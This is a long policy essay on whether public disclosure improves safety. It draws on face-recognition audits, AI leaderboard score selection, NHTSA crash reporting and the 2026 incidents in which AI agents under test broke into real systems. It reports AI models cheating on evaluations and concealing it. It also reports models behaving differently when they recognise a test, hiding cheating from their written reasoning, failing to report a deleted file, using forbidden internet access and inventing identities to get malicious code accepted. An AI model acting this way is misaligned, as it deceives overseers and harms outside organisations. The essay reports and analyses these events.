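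Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows how often each product misjudged women with darker skin.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error in the first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
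| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Error rates for men with lighter skin were about 1% or less throughout, so each figure is close to the gap between the two groups. All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their gaps shrank by 18 to 30 percentage points. Allmendinger and colleagues see this narrowing as evidence that making failures visible can push AI companies to reduce them.

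Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so the comparison is weaker than one between hospitals with and without report cards. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may be limited to them. But Microsoft and Megvii nearly eliminated an error that two competitors still made on more than a fifth of the same women, and general progress in the technology can't easily explain that. Outsiders chose and ran the test, the fault was specific, and the companies could fix it by retraining a model, whereas a hospital with a high death rate rarely has such a clear fix.

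### A restriction on page after page of disclosures

In a more recent case, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that readers of the card found a safeguard that silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. A researcher who asked Fable 5 for help building an AI could get a weaker answer without knowing why.

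AI researchers protested, and Anthropic changed course the next day. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another of its models, Opus 4.8, and that software developers using its programming interface would see a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, defending it partly on national-security grounds, though some critics had objected to it as well as to the secrecy. Users therefore got an explanation through publication, but not the access they wanted, and it's debatable whether the change made anyone safer. Still, the change came within a day because the people who read the system card were the ones the safeguard affected. A less scrupulous company could also learn from this case to write less in its next system card, since users might have taken much longer to notice the safeguard without the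 disclosure.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also raise a published score without improving the product, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise their rank.

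*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some developers test several versions privately and choose which score to make public. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

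To see why this inflates a score, suppose a model's true score is 1200, but each measured score varies by about 10 points in either direction depending on which visitors happen to vote (a standard deviation of 10, roughly what the Arena's margins of error imply). The second column of the table shows the average score the developer can publish if it submits identical copies and keeps the best. In the last two columns, the versions differ, with true scores spread around 1200 by a standard deviation of 20.

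| Versions tested | Identical copies: published score | Different versions: published score | Different versions: true score of the one published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1213 | 1210 |
| 5 | 1212 | 1226 | 1221 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1234 | 1228 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1245 | 1236 |

The gain from submitting identical copies is entirely luck, but most of the gain from submitting different versions is real, because the developer has found a version that visitors prefer. That version may be no better at anything else, though, and a competitor with an equally good set of models could still rank lower if it were allowed only one submission.

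The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that each give dangerous help on 5% of all possible questions, and tests each version on a fresh set of 200 questions. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates will be about 2.8% on average, although all ten versions are equally dangerous.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, but an unscrupulous developer would exploit that kind of luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulation, because the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing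 20, which is hard to reconcile.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The Arena's operators denied favouritism and said that any developer could submit models for testing. Equal access addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, but the best of 27 scores is inflated even if every developer may submit 27 models. The researchers mainly recommended publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, so that developers could not select only their best.

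### How much can a reader correct for?

Readers can't simply subtract the inflation, because they don't know how many versions a developer tried. If each version is really no better than a rival model, and has a chance *p* of looking significantly better by luck, then:

**chance that at least one of *k* versions looks better = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

With *p* at 5% and 27 versions, the chance is 75%. The formula holds only if each version's luck is independent, but versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If the versions were identical and answered the same fixed questions, trying 27 would give the same chance as trying one.

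Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, worked out how much this similarity matters. In their scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Since outsiders can't measure how alike the hidden versions are, the method shows how many versions a developer could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. If the versions are at least moderately alike, for example, a lead might remain convincing with 17 hidden versions but not with 27.

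Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six sets of questions. They checked 394 claims that one model is better than the next one down. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before they allowed for hidden versions. One of the other three, the claim for third place, lost its support if the developer had tried as few as three versions. On a later edition of the leaderboard, a clearer lead kept its support under every correction they tried.

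Most of these claims were never sound, so hidden selection can overturn few of them. But a company that moves up three places by luck gets the same publicity as one that has improved, so it has a reason to keep trying for lucky results.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced a Llama 4 model called Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then tested the downloadable model, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

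Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't entirely hidden the substitution, but the Arena score was for a different model from the one people could download. Outsiders noticed within days because they could run the downloadable model and compare its answers with those on the Arena. They could not have done this if Meta had kept the model to itself.

### When the answers leak

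A model can also score well because it was trained on the test questions. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include test questions and answers even if the developer didn't intend it. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and co-authors at the company Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models showed little sign of memorisation.

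Training on similar questions has a comparable effect and is harder to call cheating. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The companies with the most models on the site receive the most Arena data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

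Newer models can look up the answers during the test. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises that earlier tests had used. The models passed 41.5% of attempts. The researchers read the record of each attempt and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing system's own files. Honest passes made up 26.1% of all attempts. Explicit instructions and threats of failure reduced cheating but didn't stop it.

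Kouremetis notes that Anthropic had reported near-perfect scores for one of its models on the same exercises without checking for cheating. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The scores accurately reflected the model's right answers, but readers couldn't tell how many it had reached without cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in July 2026, when it gave hacking tasks to five leading models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

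### Did scoring companies make them more open?

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have tried to use publicity to get AI developers to disclose more. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public, such as where their training data came from. The first edition, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the lowest score was 12. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said he hoped the comparison would motivate the companies to improve.

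AI developers at first seemed to disclose more after the Foundation Model Transparency Index began scoring them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 about half a year later. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which contained information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company that had not previously been public. This is strong evidence that the index caused some of the disclosure, because the companies released the information as part of the scoring.

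The gain didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and most recent edition, put the average at 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it as 41, only four points above the first edition's average. Companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used.

Part of the fall is due to changes in the index. The researchers added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. A company new to the index could lower the average even if no older company became more secretive. But some older companies' scores also fell sharply, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stricter scoring alone probably doesn't explain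 drops that large, though nobody has published scores for all three years under one set of rules.

Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. A low score on the transparency index seems to do a developer little harm, perhaps because few customers know the index exists. The index measures what companies reveal, so a developer that thoroughly describes a dangerous product could still score well.

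Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that the company was hiding a bad result. But customers used both models, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that customers treat silence as bad news. A delay like Google's could now violate California's disclosure law.

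### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect that it is being tested from small clues, such as an oddly tidy scenario or an invented company name, and act differently. The result can then mislead readers even if the developer chose a fair test and reported it honestly. Hospital patients do not recover faster because someone is measuring the death rate, and when American nursing homes brought in extra staff around inspections, people made that decision.

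In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They looked at long tasks in which the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, although we might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching.

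The likely reason is that models guess a test's purpose incorrectly. For example, an agent assigned to update a database might find a notice telling staff not to change it. If the agent believes the test measures persistence, it may continue, whereas in a real company it would stop and ask. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one both changed its results substantially, but in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose can therefore change its score, but the experiment does not show that such beliefs explain the whole gap between tests and real use.

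Published scores are hard to compare because two models that behave equally well in real use could get very different results if one is better at guessing what the testers want. With other tests or future models, the error could instead hide dangerous conduct. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

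Training can also make a model's reports about its own behavior less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which pressure on the model's written reasoning led it to mention cheating less. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while its use of cheating-related terms fell by 61%. The share of cheating it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

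An outsider who counted only the cheating that the model wrote about would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Goodhart's law applied within the training process itself, without anyone having to game the measure.

Developers are starting to observe models in use as well as test them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a pilot in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training, internal use and tests. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. If Apollo does, readers will learn what the evaluators could not see, which a score alone does not show.

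### Scores from an outside tester

Most public safety results still come from the developers. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched an alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 sets of tests that its own researchers write and run. Gray Swan publishes every result and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. With the tracker, a developer therefore can't choose the test, hide a bad score, or submit 27 versions and keep the best.

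One set of tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios.

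| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is much less certain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer learns more from knowing which model it is than from knowing which company made it.

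Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but, as Faisal points out, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Depending on that income gives it some reason not to offend them. Because the tests are artificial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did. An agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% in 25 invented scenarios may cheat more often on a customer's tasks.

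The tracker is too new to show whether developers will respond by fixing their models, as Microsoft did with its face software, or by training them on scenarios like Gray Swan's. Developers can also choose which result to advertise. Google's newest models, for example, do worse than OpenAI's on cheating but are among the best at resisting commands that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

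## What compulsory crash reports did for automated vehicles

Companies that put automated cars on public roads have had to report failures for much longer than the developers of chatbots and agents have. In the mid-2010s, California began collecting reports from companies testing these cars, and a national rule has applied since 2021. Both rules make most of what companies file public, whereas the state AI laws keep incident reports private.

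### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing services and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then, carmakers had to report only some deaths and injuries, once a quarter, and their reports didn't show which cars had automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

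The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

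NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. The table shows how soon a company must report a crash after learning of it.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
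| Only property damage, if it exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The first amendment, in August 2021, changed little of substance. The second took effect in May 2023 and gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). They still had only one day to report the worst crashes until June 2025, when the third amendment gave them five days for those too. NHTSA explained that its staff often didn't follow up for several days, while companies had to keep people on call at weekends.

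The third amendment also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. A fall in the published count after that month therefore wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.

In May 2026 NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency turned down requests to add mileage, near misses and outside verification, mainly because they would burden companies. The present burden is light, since the agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking around two hours, at a total labour cost to companies of about $2.4 million.

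### What the public file leaves out

NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month. A company can ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Readers could usually learn what the software did only from that account.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance engaged, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected with it. In another case, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted details of the crash (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Journalists keep having to identify such crashes themselves. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*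 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three in November.

Tesla doesn't redact everything. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's account of a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour. A passenger later said they had sought medical care.

The file also leaves out crashes that companies never hear about. A carmaker must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can come from a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story as well as from the car. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA about two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called a month after the crash. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed that programme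 to transmit crash data.

Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. One company receives data from its cars and learns of 90, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 30. The public file makes the first company's system look three times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this difference, but a company with poor crash data still looks safer under the rule.

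Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can receive data from its cars to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, replying that the definition already covers information from any source. But that doesn't help when a company has no information because it chose not to collect any.

### Counting how often a human took over

California tried to measure both how often automated cars crashed and how well the technology worked. Companies testing these cars with a human behind the wheel had to file a yearly count of disengagements, the times when the automation switched off or the human took over. They also reported the miles driven, so journalists could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

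The ranking depended heavily on where the companies drove. If two companies tested identical cars that needed a takeover every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 500 miles downtown, the company that did more of its driving in the suburbs would rank higher.

| | Suburban miles | Downtown miles | Takeovers counted | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 3,448 |
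| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 180 = 181 | 552 |
| Company B, counting only the tenth of takeovers it considers important | 10,000 | 90,000 | 18 | 5,556 |

Company A looks six times better than B because it chose easier roads. B can then overtake A by changing what it counts.

Something similar happened with Apple's test cars. Apple's filing for 2018 showed an average of about 1.1 miles per disengagement. From July of that year, Apple also reported a separate count of only "important" takeovers, those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a broken traffic rule, and these occurred about once every 2,000 miles. The two figures cover different months, but an almost two-thousandfold difference is too large to be explained by improvements to the cars over a summer, so most of it must come from the narrower definition.

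A company could also lower its count by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. If that happened, the lower count would have looked like progress in the public reports.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the tests, has now abandoned the measure. Under rules it approved in April 2026, companies report a takeover only when the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automation from driving reliably. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule produced too many reports of routine and precautionary takeovers. The new count should contain less noise, but companies now have to judge what counts as a failure. If a car makes a bad turn while its sensors and software are working as designed, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

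The new rules also cover failures that involve neither a takeover nor a crash. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), companies with certain permits must report cars that become immobilised, and since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond. Because an officer issues the notice, the company doesn't control whether the event enters the record.

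### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then, with her trapped underneath, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but didn't mention it aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out too. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the full video.

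The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA for its incomplete reports, $112,500 to California's utilities commission, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were trivial for a company of that size. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators hurt it far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

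We can't attribute all of this to the concealment. Cruise might have lost its permits over the dragging even if staff had described it at once, and General Motors blamed cost and competition for its decision. But the case suggests that a company deciding whether to report a failure should worry more about losing permission to operate than about the fine. It also shows why a second record matters, since the DMV couldn't have discovered the omission from Cruise's written account alone.

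### Investigations and recalls

Crash reports have led directly to investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A single driver or police department probably wouldn't have noticed that pattern. NHTSA says crash reports on driver-assistance systems have informed "numerous" investigations.

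Some cases have led to recalls. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. In May 2025, after an NHTSA inquiry that drew partly on crash reports, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over software that had let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Such recalls are usually software updates, which can reach the whole fleet quickly.

NHTSA also checks whether the companies are reporting properly. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

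A rule that covers only crashes would have missed three other dangers, which reached regulators in different ways because nobody had crashed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the agency told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of automated cars interfering with emergency vehicles. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that in November California barred Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", though Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

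### Crashes per mile

For cars, the exposure is the number of miles driven. If one fleet has 50 injury crashes in 100 million miles and another has 10 in 5 million, the first has five times as many crashes but a quarter of the crash rate. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its data alone.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By its own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. If the human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo.

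Waymo's apparent advantage could still be partly due to bias. Companies must report crashes that human drivers often don't report to the police, so Waymo's researchers adjust the human figures upwards. NHTSA has estimated that police don't hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. If the human rate in the example were 4 per million miles after that correction, the police figure would be about 2.7. Waymo's cars would still look much safer without the correction, but their advantage would be 73% instead of 82%.

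Other differences are harder to adjust for. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and even a comparison within the same city can miss differences between streets, hours and weather. A driverless taxi has no driver to injure and often travels empty, so the same collision can hurt fewer people. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Comparing Waymo with that average is a fair way to judge whether replacing average drivers would prevent injuries, but not whether the software drives better than a sober person in a new car.

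Waymo's mileage is also too small for a firm comparison of deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to only about three deaths in 270 million miles. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance.

Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash count with NHTSA's crash data, though they rely largely on the company for the number of miles driven. Being able to check the crash count makes Waymo's crash rate more credible than a safety score for which the developer supplies both the number of failures and the number of trials.

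### Did reporting make companies behave differently?

Compulsory reports clearly made crashes more visible. They also changed companies' conduct in particular cases, because NHTSA could follow a report with an investigation and a recall. It is much less clear whether companies drove more carefully or designed safer cars because they knew their crashes would become public.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't settle whether the order made its cars safer, because Waymo already had strong reasons to avoid crashes. It could be sued, lose passengers' trust or lose its permits, as Cruise did. The order also applied to almost the whole industry at once, so unlike in the mine study, researchers have no comparison group of similar companies that were exempt. Because the same order created both the duty to report and the public file, researchers also can't tell whether publishing the reports achieved more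 than NHTSA could have with confidential ones.

The 2025 amendment could help test whether compulsory reporting restrained carmakers. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which the worst outcome is a towed car, but driverless fleets must still report their own crashes of this kind. If insurers' records showed that such crashes became more common with driver assistance but not in driverless fleets, that would suggest that reporting had restrained carmakers. Researchers would need to know which system was on at the time of each crash, and for many privately owned cars even the manufacturer doesn't have that information.

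## What followed when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said publicly that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Carmakers must report crashes, but AI developers had no comparable duty at the time. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's, so the episode is useful for judging the effects of disclosure.

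### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first announcement on July 16, 2026. It reported in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff had detected and stopped the intrusion but couldn't tell whose model was responsible.

A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to a group of the company's own agents that were taking a test of hacking skill. The next day, staff linked those agents to the breach. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21 that the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test.

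OpenAI could have acted sooner. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), it admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

On July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been trying to break into invented companies as an exercise. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding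 with its testing partner, Irregular. One model took data from a real company whose name matched the invented one. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic and two of the three affected organisations did not notice any of this at the time. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as serious. By then, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

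The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a hacking test. AISI discovered the problem through its own security monitoring.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the model identified it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
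| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From July 10 | July 20 | July 21 |
| First three intrusions (Anthropic) | April or later | July 24 | July 30 |
| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | September 9 |
| Unsanctioned actions (AISI) | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 18 | By October 7 | October 9 |

For these incidents, a shorter reporting deadline would have saved days or weeks, while better monitoring could have saved months. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion.

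### How much a search can miss

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 would have had about a 36% chance. A developer that finds nothing in such a sample has therefore learned little about events this rare.

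The larger search had two stages. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with a 70% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

Unlike the companies, AISI published the number of runs for each model that misbehaved, so readers can calculate rates. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

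These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. The rates are also a weak basis for ranking the two models because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

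### What outsiders found

Outsiders soon found activity that OpenAI's first accounts had not covered. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, summarises the findings of Transluce, an independent laboratory. Using public web records, Transluce found three occasions in May and June when agents tried and failed to break into providers of public data after they could not get the data normally. It linked two of these attempts to OpenAI's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. It also found similar behaviour as early as March 6, two months before the first event in OpenAI's published timeline, though nobody has established that those earlier agents were OpenAI's.

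In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites afterward. Later that month, OpenAI said it was notifying dozens of third parties and that reviewing its logs would take months. Its August report had described one breach in detail but was far from a full list of what its agents had done.

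Transluce and the volunteers could do this work only because the agents had left traces on public websites. They could not have found an agent that misbehaved entirely within a company's own systems.

### What the organisations say they changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced new safeguards. The table separates the measures each said it had already taken from those it had only promised or had not finished when it published its account.

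| Organisation | Already in place, by its own account | Promised or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (August 26) | Monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or tests; a rule that staff pause activity if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes; its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold | More isolated test environments; automatic shutdown for severe problems |
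| Anthropic (August 31) | Software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; safety practices for outside testers | Manual review of some training environments that remain paused; further tests of its isolation |
| AISI (August 4) | An end to the affected runs within an hour of the alert | Tighter limits on internet access; monitoring during tests; checks that tasks are solvable; an audit of past tests |

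Outsiders have verified more about the incidents than about these remedies. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents' behaviour and published their own report. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored and try to trick the scoring. The emphasis differed from OpenAI's first account, in which the agents were simply trying to get the solutions.

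Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. Like the investigation at OpenAI, this one was set up to explain the incidents. An auditor checking the remedies would instead test whether alerts reach the right people and whether staff pause a run when they can't clear an alert.

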